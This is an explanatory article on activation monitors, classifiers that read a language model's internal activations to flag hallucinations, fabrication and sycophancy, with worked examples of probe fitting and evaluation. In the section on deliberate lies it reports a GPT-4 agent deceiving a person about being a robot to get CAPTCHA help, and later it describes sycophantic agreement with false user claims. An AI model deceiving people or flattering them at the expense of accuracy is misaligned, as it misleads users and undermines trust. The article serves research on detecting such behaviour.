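# Activation monitors for detecting hallucination in language models

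## Hallucination, activations and linear monitors

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model, reads its activations (the numbers it computes as it writes), and scores how likely the text is to be false. Language models state invented facts as fluently and confidently as real ones, so tone barely helps a reader tell them apart. The monitor looks for signs of falsehood in the activations instead, and it doesn't need a search engine or a second model.

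Suppose someone asks a chatbot for research on night shifts and memory, and it credits a decline in recall to a 2011 study by "Hartwell and Osei" that does not exist. As the model writes, a monitor gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a score between 0 and 1. The scores stay near 0.05 over the opening phrases, jump to 0.6 at "Hart", reach 0.8 by "Osei", and drop again when the sentence returns to generalities. With the alarm set at 0.5, the interface could underline both names before the sentence ends. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a token-by-token monitor of this sort in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* and trained it partly on answers to prompts that asked for references.

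### Four senses of "hallucination"

Most people would call the invented study a hallucination, but the word is now used for almost every kind of error. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by an Oxford machine-learning group, opens by describing this shift. The loose usage matters for monitors because they learn from labelled examples, and four common senses of the word require different labels.

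A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, regardless of why the model made it. Labelers must check the statement against outside sources.

A contextual hallucination is a statement that a supplied document does not support. If a company's revenue grew by 6 per cent but its report misprints the figure as 4, a summary that gives 6 per cent is a contextual hallucination even though it is true, while one that repeats the misprint is faithful to the document but false. A labeller therefore needs only the document to check a statement. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, observed that most earlier research used "hallucination" in this sense, but they studied whether statements were true instead.

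Hallucination can mean a model's tendency to fabricate when unsure. A single statement can't show whether a model has this tendency, because a made-up date may happen to be correct, and a model can be wrong without fabricating if it repeats a misconception that was common in its training data. To label the tendency, researchers can ask the model about people who never existed, or ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. Trait directions are meant to capture this tendency. They are computed by contrasting a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it does not.

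A deliberate lie is a falsehood that a model produces even though the right answer is available to it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) distinguishes such lies from falsehoods produced through ignorance, and cites a case that OpenAI documented. An agent built on GPT-4 wrote in its private scratchpad that it should not reveal it was a robot, and then, to get help with a CAPTCHA, told a person that it had a vision impairment. To label an answer as a lie, a labeller needs both a fact-check and evidence of what the model would answer if it had no reason to deceive.

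A monitor trained on one set of labels may detect some of the other failures, but it isn't guaranteed to. Papers that report success at "hallucination detection" have usually tested only one of the four failures.

### From tokens to a score

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment from the token's own vector and from earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers, each activation holds 4,096 numbers. Because every layer adds to the same sum, researchers can treat the layers' outputs as points in one shared space, as Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. After the last layer,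 the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activation at "Osei" carries traces of everything before that name and nothing after it. This is why a monitor can work while the model is still writing its answer. Researchers compare layers across models of different sizes by their relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers in the model. Layer 20 is at a relative depth of 0.63 in Llama 2-7B and 0.42 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers.

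The usual monitor is linear. It has learned a direction w, with as many numbers as the activation h, and an offset b, and it computes

score = w·h + b

The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For an activation of three numbers, let w be (0.5, −1, 2), h be (2, 1, 0.5) and b be −0.5. The products are 1, −1 and 1, which sum to 1, and adding b gives a score of 0.5. A positive score means that the activation lies on the "error" side of a flat boundary, and a larger one means it is further from that boundary. Most monitors then apply the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1; here 0.5 becomes 0.62. Computing the score takes a few thousand multiplications per token, while the model performs billions.

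A monitor needs a threshold to turn the score into an alarm. The example sets off the alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of direction. Azaria and Mitchell tested a classifier whose score stood for truth rather than error on 245 sentences generated by the model OPT-6.7B. With a threshold of 0.5, it classified 64 per cent of them correctly. They then used 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88, and the same classifier was correct on 71 per cent of the rest.

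### Grading a monitor

Because accuracy depends heavily on the threshold, most papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just "AUC"), which doesn't require choosing one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct statement. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

For example, a monitor might score fifteen statements, five of which are errors. The errors score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The ten correct statements score 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. The top two errors each score higher than all ten correct statements, and the other three score higher than nine, seven and four of them. The error therefore has the higher score in 40 of the 50 possible pairs of an error and a correct statement. The AUROC is this fraction, 40/50, or 0.80.

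In practice, someone running the monitor will want to know how many errors it catches for a tolerable number of false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of correct statements that trigger the alarm, and recall is the share of errors that do. A false-positive rate of 10 per cent allows one false alarm among the ten correct statements, so the threshold can be lowered to just above 0.60. Three of the five errors score above that, so recall at a 10 per cent false-positive rate is 60 per cent.

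The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a second monitor ranks two correct statements highest, then all five errors, then the other eight correct statements. Each error ranks above eight of the ten correct statements, so the AUROC is again 0.80. But with one false alarm allowed, this monitor catches no errors.

When errors are rare, a monitor with respectable recall can still raise mostly false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 statements are false, the first monitor catches 30 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 true statements, so fewer than one in four of its alarms is correct.

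### Detectors that read only the output

Activation monitors are an alternative to simpler methods that use only the model's output. The most basic of these uses the probability the model gives to each token it writes. A low probability suggests that the model is uncertain. Some papers report this as perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) combines the probabilities over the whole answer, adjusts for its length, and calls the result confidence.

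The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's wording as well as its truth. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7B assigned the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability some 400,000 times that of a true but longer sentence, "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". When sentences are negated, the false ones can even tend to be more probable than the true ones. LLaMA-2-70B's most likely country after the words "The city of Paris is not in" is France, and Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of −0.63 between probability and truth across a set of such negated sentences.

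Entropy is computed from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model picked. The formula is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when two share it equally. High entropy may mean that the model is unsure of a fact, or only that the fact has several natural phrasings.

Semantic entropy deals with that ambiguity. The detector samples several answers to the same question, often ten, and a second model groups those that entail each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The detector then applies the entropy formula to the groups. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of zero, while a split of six, three and one among three different dates gives 0.90. The method requires several answers and a round of comparisons for every question. Sebastian Farquhar, one of its inventors, described another limitation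 in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." For example, a model that gives the same wrong date ten times has a semantic entropy of zero.

The last alternative is self-assessment, or asking the model whether its own sentence contains a hallucination. When Obeso and colleagues tested this on two Llama models, AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. Further training for the task barely helped. A stronger outside model can do better. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly classified 84 per cent of the OPT-6.7B sentences, compared with 71 per cent for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

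Activation monitors sometimes beat these methods. The table compares linear probes, classifiers of the form w·h + b, with a measure of the output on the same test.

| Source | Model and task | Output measure | AUROC, output | AUROC, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, long factual answers | Entropy | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | Entropy | 0.94 | 0.92 |
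| Suresh and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, average of three question sets | Entropy | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, the same three sets | Entropy | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Roy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | Confidence | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the amount of training data. Roy and colleagues had 500 questions for training and testing combined, while Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 annotated answers. Answer length also seems to matter, since the clearest win for a probe is on long text, where a low probability often reflects only the choice of phrase. For short questions with one answer, plain entropy is a sensible first method to try. Roy and colleagues stress one advantage of activations that doesn't depend on these scores, which is that a probe can read them before the model has produced any output to measure.

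### History: the work of 2022 and 2023

The idea that truth might correspond to a direction in activation space developed within about a year. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for such a direction without using labels. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and subtracted each group's average activation to remove the difference between the two words. Then they searched for a projection whose probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions minimised [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is 0. The method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2 for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 for a classifier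 trained with labels. When a run of wrongly answered questions in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, the projection's accuracy stayed above 80. But other features can also satisfy both conditions, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later argued that the most prominent one need not be knowledge.

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements on six topics, labelled true or false, and always held one topic back for testing. Their classifier, SAPLMA, was a small neural network with three hidden layers, although later papers sometimes list it among linear probes. At the best layer it reached 71 per cent accuracy on OPT-6.7B and 83 per cent on Llama 2-7B. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that a model trained only to predict text might encode truth because truth helps to predict what comes next. For example, a text that says the sun orbits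 the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* has since reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model, whose training data put true statements next to true ones and false statements next to false ones. Also in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which, according to Suresh and colleagues, shifts a model's activations towards a "truthful" direction while it writes. This was an early form of what researchers now call steering.

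By then, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that SAPLMA's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that they had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training set. Marks and Tegmark responded by testing probes on deliberately simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the sets where likelihood and truth differ, so the truth direction did not simply represent plausibility. Adding a truth direction to the activations of false statements also made the models more likely to label them true. But Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models were very likely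 to get right, and they conceded that such statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". An invented study of night shifts is a harder case, because the model may have no correct information to compare it with.

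## How a hallucination direction is found

To build a monitor that might catch the invented study, a researcher needs labelled examples of true and false text, and a rule that turns them into the direction w and the offset b. Most published work follows the same five steps:

1. Collect several hundred to several thousand examples, usually questions with answers.
2. Label each example 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it does not.
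3. Run the language model over every example and save its activation at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer.
4. Fit w and b so that errors tend to score higher than correct examples.
5. Score examples that played no part in the fitting, and compute the AUROC.

The language model stays the same throughout. After step 3, each example is a row of a few thousand numbers with a label, and the fitting uses ordinary statistics.

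In *Grounding Probes* (2026), for example, one model reads answers that another model wrote, and the probe uses the reading model's average activation over all the answer's tokens. It ignores the source passage's tokens because faithful and unfaithful answers about the same passage share them. The method then rescales each dimension, compresses the result and applies logistic regression. These steps combine into a single weight vector w and bias b, so scoring an answer takes under half a millisecond once the activations are available.

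### Where the labels come from

Labels are easiest to get from prewritten answer pairs. In a paired-answer test, a benchmark supplies a true and a false answer to each question, and the model only reads them. Because both answers follow the same question, a probe can't succeed just by recognising hard questions. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, ran three models on up to 400 items from each of four datasets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Linear probes at the best layer had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.

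These tests disadvantage rival methods that sample several answers, because those methods measure how much the model's own answers vary, which has little to do with whether a particular prewritten answer is true. None of them scored above 0.541, which Aiersilan attributes to the test rather than the methods. A probe may also pick up differences in wording between the true and false answers.

A more serious problem is that a deployed monitor has to judge text that the model writes itself. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and 817 TruthfulQA examples. A probe reached 0.943 on prewritten pairs. But when they scored the model's own answers using the difference between the average activations of true and false prewritten answers, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The corresponding direction for the model's own answers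 was almost at right angles to the one from prewritten answers (a cosine of −0.095). The test covered only one model and one dataset, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a direction from prewritten answers will work on answers the model writes itself.

Another way to label answers is to let the model respond and then grade the response. Many researchers grade automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. They count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below a threshold, often 0.3. This can mislabel correct answers. If the reference is "1969" and the model writes "Neil Armstrong first walked on the Moon in July 1969", only one of the model's ten words matches, so the answer scores 0.18 and is labeled a hallucination.

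*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels from ROUGE-L and from a language model judge with the verdicts of human annotators on 200 answers. Only 40 per cent of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74 per cent of those the judge marked. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures may be better on ordinary data. The choice of labels can greatly change how accurate a detector appears. On one set of answers from Mistral-7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with the judge's.

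Judges can also apply the wrong standard. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for 900 answers and compared them with several kinds of automatic label. A judge that applies the standard for contextual hallucination to a factual question checks only whether the reference supports the answer, so it will mark a correct answer as a hallucination if the answer adds a true detail that the short reference lacks. Most judges came closer to the human labels when asked about factual correctness instead. But overall, the automatic methods agreed with a human annotator much less than two human annotators agreed with each other.

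Bad labels harm both the training and the testing of detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that noisy training labels made supervised detectors worse, and that test labels from a language model inflated the scores of detectors that were also based on language models.

Some researchers accept noisy labels as the price of having many of them. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had Llama-2-7B answer some 15,000 questions about supplied passages, including questions that the passage didn't answer. They then labelled each answer in two ways:

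- Simple rules accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer word for word or, failing that, if a sentence-comparison model gave the two a similarity of at least 0.72. If the question had no answer, the rules looked for phrases such as "cannot determine".
- A second language model, Mistral-7B, read the passage and decided whether it supported the answer. The probes learned mainly from these verdicts.

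The rules are crude. For example, "It was Lyon, not Paris" passes if the reference is "Paris". The checking that takes the most compute happens only once. Afterwards the probe needs no passage, reference or judge, and it adds less than 7 milliseconds to an answer that takes over 4 seconds to generate. This is the "distillation" in the paper's title. Because the probe learns to predict Mistral's verdicts, it will tend to reproduce any mistake that Mistral makes consistently. The probe detects contextual hallucination, because its labels are based on whether a passage supports the answer.

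Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a monitor on semantic entropy instead of graded answers. They saved an activation from one answer to each question, sampled ten more answers, and computed the entropy of those ten answers' meanings. Then they divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the threshold that kept values closest to their group's average. For example, entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9 would split between 0.3 and 1.6. They trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the saved activation, so the finished monitor doesn't need extra answers.

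On familiar tasks, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on graded answers. On unfamiliar tasks, their AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its activations than correctness, which depends on the outside world. To test whether the probe responds to uncertainty, they also gave the model trivia questions, each with a passage containing its answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

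Like semantic entropy itself, these probes miss mistakes that a model makes consistently, and they can also learn shortcuts. On a set of biomedical questions, even probes on the earliest layers of Llama-2-7B predicted semantic entropy very well. Kossen and colleagues traced this to the many yes-no questions in the set, which allow few answers, so the probe probably only had to recognise the type of question.

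### Three ways to fit the direction

The simplest direction is the difference of means. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the errors and μ₀ the average of the correct examples. Then

w = δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Fisher's linear discriminant also uses Σ, the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together around the averages of the two classes:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

If all dimensions have the same variance and none are correlated, this is the mean difference again, apart from its length.

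Regularised logistic regression doesn't compute averages. It searches for the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ −[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here the second Σ is an ordinary sum over the examples, yᵢ is an example's label, and pᵢ is the logistic function of w·hᵢ + b, the predicted probability of an error. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. If an example is an error, predicting 0.9 adds 0.1 and predicting 0.01 adds 4.6. The term ½‖w‖² penalises large weights, and a smaller C makes that penalty matter more.

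A small example shows how the mean difference and Fisher's direction can differ. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Correct statements average (0, 0) and errors average (1, 0). In both classes, x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian (bell-shaped), each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

The mean difference is (1, 0), so the score is x₁. The average scores of the two classes are one standard deviation apart. For Gaussian classes with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is this gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here d = 1, so the AUROC is 0.76.

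Fisher's formula gives (2.78, −2.22), which points the same way as (1, −0.8), so the score is now x₁ − 0.8x₂. The gap between the averages is still 1, because x₂ averages 0 in both classes. But the variance of the score falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. This raises d to 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88.

On its own, x₂ can't distinguish errors from correct statements, but it can be used to estimate part of the noise in x₁. Suppose x₂ measures how formal the text is, and formal text also raises x₁. Subtracting 0.8x₂ then corrects for formality, which makes errors easier to detect.

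The correction works only while the correlation holds. If the correlation between x₁ and x₂ were −0.8 in a new kind of text, Fisher's direction would add noise instead of removing it, and its AUROC would fall to 0.66, while the mean difference would still score 0.76. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the covariance correction only on data like the training data, and the plain mean difference elsewhere. They also found that steering with mean differences had more effect on a model's output. Fisher's direction in the example is 39 degrees from the line along which the two classes differ, so it is better suited to detecting errors than to showing how the model represents them.

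### Estimating the covariance in 4,000 dimensions

In the example, the correlation was known, but here it must be estimated from data. A real activation has about 4,000 dimensions, so Σ has some eight million distinct entries. Lee and colleagues had 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA and fitted their probes on four-fifths of them at a time, or about 3,300, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in any of their three main models. With fewer examples than dimensions, the training examples don't vary at all in some directions, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and Fisher's formula can't be used. With somewhat more data the inverse exists, but the formula gives enormous weight to directions that happen to vary little in the training set.

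*Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) cites a proof by Bickel and Levina that the error rate of Fisher's method approaches one half, the same as guessing, as the number of dimensions grows without limit relative to the number of examples. However, according to *Asymptotic Generalization Bound of Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2012), the number of examples the method needs is proportional to the number of dimensions, not to the millions of entries in Σ. Tens of thousands of examples may therefore be enough, but many hallucination datasets are much smaller.

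The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with the identity matrix I. *A Taxonomy of Big Data for Optimal Predictive Machine Learning* (2015) gives the formula as

(1 − α)Σ + αI

Setting α = 0 gives Fisher's method, and α = 1 gives the mean difference. In the two-number example, α = 0.5 halves the correlation and gives an AUROC of 0.84. Shrinkage hurts in that example because the true covariance is known, but it helps when the covariance estimate is mostly noise. The penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect, because it discourages large weights, and a direction in which activations barely vary needs a large weight to influence the score.

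### How much the mean difference explains

Lee and colleagues measured what each of these ingredients contributes. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with prewritten answers from TruthfulQA and dialogue replies from HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| What the probe uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference only | 0.834 |
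| Mean difference and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Fisher's direction with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| All dimensions, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| All dimensions, logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean difference | 0.499 |

Given an error and a correct answer, the mean difference alone ranks them the wrong way round about one time in six. Penalised regression does so about one time in twenty. Fisher's direction with shrinkage closes 73 per cent of the gap between the two methods, which suggests that most of the gap comes from correlated noise, as in the two-number example. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from non-Gaussian distributions or from the penalty's tendency to ignore unhelpful dimensions. When they rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting, the regression's AUROC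 dropped to 0.790, probably because the rescaling amplified directions that contained mostly noise.

The drop to 0.499 shows that linear probes need the mean difference, but it doesn't show that the other dimensions are useless. A linear probe could hardly have scored anything else, because removing the component along δ gives the two classes the same average. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation. (The proof doesn't cover AUROC, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can sometimes still rank better than chance.) In the two-number example, removing x₁ leaves only x₂, which has an AUROC of 0.5, yet adding x₂ to x₁ raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

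The mean difference accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance in the activations, so methods that look for the directions of greatest variance tend to miss it. On TruthfulQA, the five directions of greatest variance gave an AUROC of 0.795, while five directions chosen using the labels gave 0.926. The mean difference also varies between kinds of hallucination. Directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of about 0.12.

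Lee and colleagues then tested how many neurons a probe needs, where a neuron is one of the 4,000 or so numbers in the activation. They fitted a regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, kept the 200 neurons with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on those alone. Its AUROC was 0.933, compared with 0.950 for a probe using all neurons. They report this as recovering 98.3 per cent of the full AUROC, but that overstates the result, because random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and would recover 53 per cent. If only the AUROC above 0.5 is counted, the 200 neurons keep about 96 per cent, which is still impressive for a twentieth of the activation.

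However, the signal appears to be spread across many neurons that carry overlapping information, and the selected neurons are not special "hallucination neurons". A probe on 100 neurons picked at random scored 0.840, slightly more than the mean difference across the whole activation. When Lee and colleagues repeated the selection on five different parts of the data, only four neurons made the top twenty every time.

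### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe fails when errors and correct statements differ but have the same average activations. Suppose errors lie at −2 and +2 along some direction and correct statements lie at 0. Both classes average 0, so a linear score can't separate them, but a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, could learn that both extremes indicate errors. However, an MLP can also work out an answer that the language model never computed. *Grounding Probes* gives this as a reason to prefer linear probes when the aim is to learn what the activations contain.

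For whole answers, the extra flexibility has done little to improve detection. Lee and colleagues' MLP came within 0.002 of penalised regression in all nine combinations, and Aiersilan's two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.01 in all twelve. Lee and colleagues also built more elaborate designs to test particular ideas about the signal, but none scored above 0.890, compared with 0.952 for the regression. Averaging probes from several layers raised the regression's score by only 0.002.

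Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their probes scored individual tokens in freely written answers, with labels from a model that could search the web. On long factual answers, the AUROC was 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.95 for the MLP. On trivia it was 0.83 and 0.92, and on medical answers the linear probe was slightly ahead, with 0.96 against 0.95. But their results table has identical figures for AUROC and accuracy in every row, which is very unlikely to be right, so recall at a 10 per cent false-positive rate is a safer guide. By that measure, the MLP gained only 1 to 3 percentage points on long and medical answers, but it raised recall on trivia from 17 to 69 per cent.

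Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different tasks, since they scored whole prewritten answers, while Liang and Wang scored tokens as the model generated them. Prewritten answers are probably not the main reason. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes on English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mix of the two. Some of its probes score well from the prompt alone, so its prompts cannot each have come with one true and one false answer. Yet the MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.01 in only two of eighteen comparisons, and by 0.03 at most. In its worst comparison, it trailed by 0.19.

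Scoring tokens is a more plausible explanation for the MLP's advantage over the linear probe. Invented names, dates and citations may each affect the activations differently, and an MLP can apply different tests to different kinds of token. But Liang and Wang trained their MLP with a four-part objective that included focal loss, which concentrates training on difficult tokens and helps when hallucinated tokens are rare. Without focal loss, the AUROC fell by 0.37, far more than the difference between the MLP and the linear probe on any dataset. Some of the MLP's advantage may therefore come from the training objective.

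Liang and Wang's linear probe may also have been a weak baseline. Its recall of 17 per cent is surprisingly low, given that Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on trivia answers from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Changing only the strength of the linear probe's regularisation penalty can reverse a comparison like this. On the chat versions of Lee and colleagues' three models, an MLP scored 0.950, while logistic regression scored 0.935 with C = 1, a common default, and 0.957 with C = 0.001, a stronger penalty. A fair test of whether token-level detection needs a nonlinear probe would give both probes the same labels and training objective, and tune the linear probe's penalty first.

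## Directions for sycophancy, malice and a tendency to fabricate

Most of the probes described so far learn from graded answers, but a trait direction can be found without them. A researcher describes a character trait, has the model act it out, and compares its activations with those it produces when told to do the opposite. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and many papers use that name for the resulting directions. Three of the traits relate to false statements: hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and "evil".

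### From a description to a score

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, rebuilt the procedure for six traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to filter the answers. Together, their accounts give these steps:

1. Describe the trait in a few sentences.
2. Write five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair induces the trait and the other suppresses it.
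3. Write 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, and have the model answer each one under all ten prompts. This yields 200 answers.
4. Have a second language model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Keep only coherent answers that show the behaviour their prompt asked for.
5. Average each remaining answer's activations at one layer over all its tokens, then average over the answers in each group.
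6. Subtract the average of the "suppress" group from the average of the "induce" group.

In symbols, with ā for a group's average activation,

v = ā(induce) − ā(suppress)

This is again a difference of means, but the labels come from prompts rather than fact-checks. The filter in step 4 matters because a model may refuse to act out a trait such as evil, and refusals in the "induce" group would pull its average towards the other group's. For models that reason before they answer, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens after the reasoning.

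To score a new activation h, the monitor projects it onto the direction:

score = h·v / ‖v‖

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the "induce" group averages (4, 5) and the "suppress" group averages (1, 1). Their difference, v, is (3, 4), which has length 5. The two averages score 6.4 and 1.4, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 3.9. A new activation of (2, 3) scores (2 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 3.6, just below the threshold. A raw score is hard to interpret without reference points like these, which depend on the model and the layer. The layer used is usually somewhere in the middle of the model.

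### What the hallucination direction measures

Izawa and colleagues define a hallucinating model as one that "tries to fabricate facts or details in order to appear more knowledgeable". Their inducing prompts tell the model to invent dates and statistics when it is unsure, while their suppressing prompts tell it to admit what it doesn't know. Asked about night shifts and memory, the model might cite an invented study by Hartwell and Osei under an inducing prompt, and reply that it can't name a specific study under a suppressing one. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer.

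If the model has learned the misconception that bats are blind, it is confident in that answer, and neither prompt should change it. The same false statement then appears in both groups and cancels out in the subtraction. The direction therefore measures a tendency to fabricate, and there is no obvious reason for it to respond to misconceptions. It may also respond to invented details that happen to be true.

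*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) draws a related distinction using only the model's behaviour. Some wrong answers become right when the question is rephrased, which shows that the model could access the knowledge. Others recur however the question is phrased. A learned misconception would probably fall into the second group, but a fabrication that the model repeats every time might too. This test therefore can't replace a measure of the tendency to fabricate.

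Besides fabrication, the two contrasted groups also differ in confidence, in the amount of specific detail, and in whether the model is obeying an instruction to make things up. A monitor has to catch inventions that nobody asked for, and steering gives some evidence that the direction is relevant to those too. When Izawa and colleagues added trait directions at the right layer, the traits became much stronger even under system prompts meant to suppress them. Steering changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 0.5 per cent for only one of the six traits, hallucination, so that direction has some connection with factual accuracy.

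The hallucination direction may also have a strong connection with style. Izawa and colleagues traced the trait directions to a few attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads contributed strongly to all six traits, including hallucination, evil, humour and passion. Changing these heads mostly altered the style of the text and had little effect on its factual content. A high hallucination score may therefore partly reflect a departure from the model's usual style.

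Two other results suggest that hallucination is hard to capture this way. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote system prompts that called for different levels of each trait, and the researchers checked whether the projections rose with the level. The relationship was "notably weak" for hallucination, which they attributed to the behaviour's complexity. Another possible reason is that even when a prompt encourages fabrication, the model has occasion to fabricate only when a question goes beyond what it knows.

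*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested eight trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B that had perfectly separated held-out examples of acted-out traits (AUROC of 1). The researchers projected two kinds of training text onto these directions. Both kinds taught the model the same seven false facts, but in different ways. The sycophancy direction separated the two kinds on every fact, while the hallucination direction scored them about equally. The hallucination direction may still detect falsehood, since both kinds of text were false. But the results show that a perfect score on acted-out traits is a poor guide to how a direction will respond to other text.

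### Sycophancy: agreement, praise and backing down

Sycophancy is a promising target for a monitor because the model often has the right answer but agrees with the user instead. However, the trait description used for the direction combines praising the user with agreeing with them, and it doesn't distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise of the user. They used simple sums and facts that the model answered correctly without pressure from the user. If a user states that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's view, answering "5" is sycophantic agreement, while answering "6" to a user who said 6 is genuine agreement. They also added praise such as "You are brilliant" to some answers, both right and wrong. For each behaviour,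 they then computed the difference between the mean activations on examples that showed it and on all other examples.

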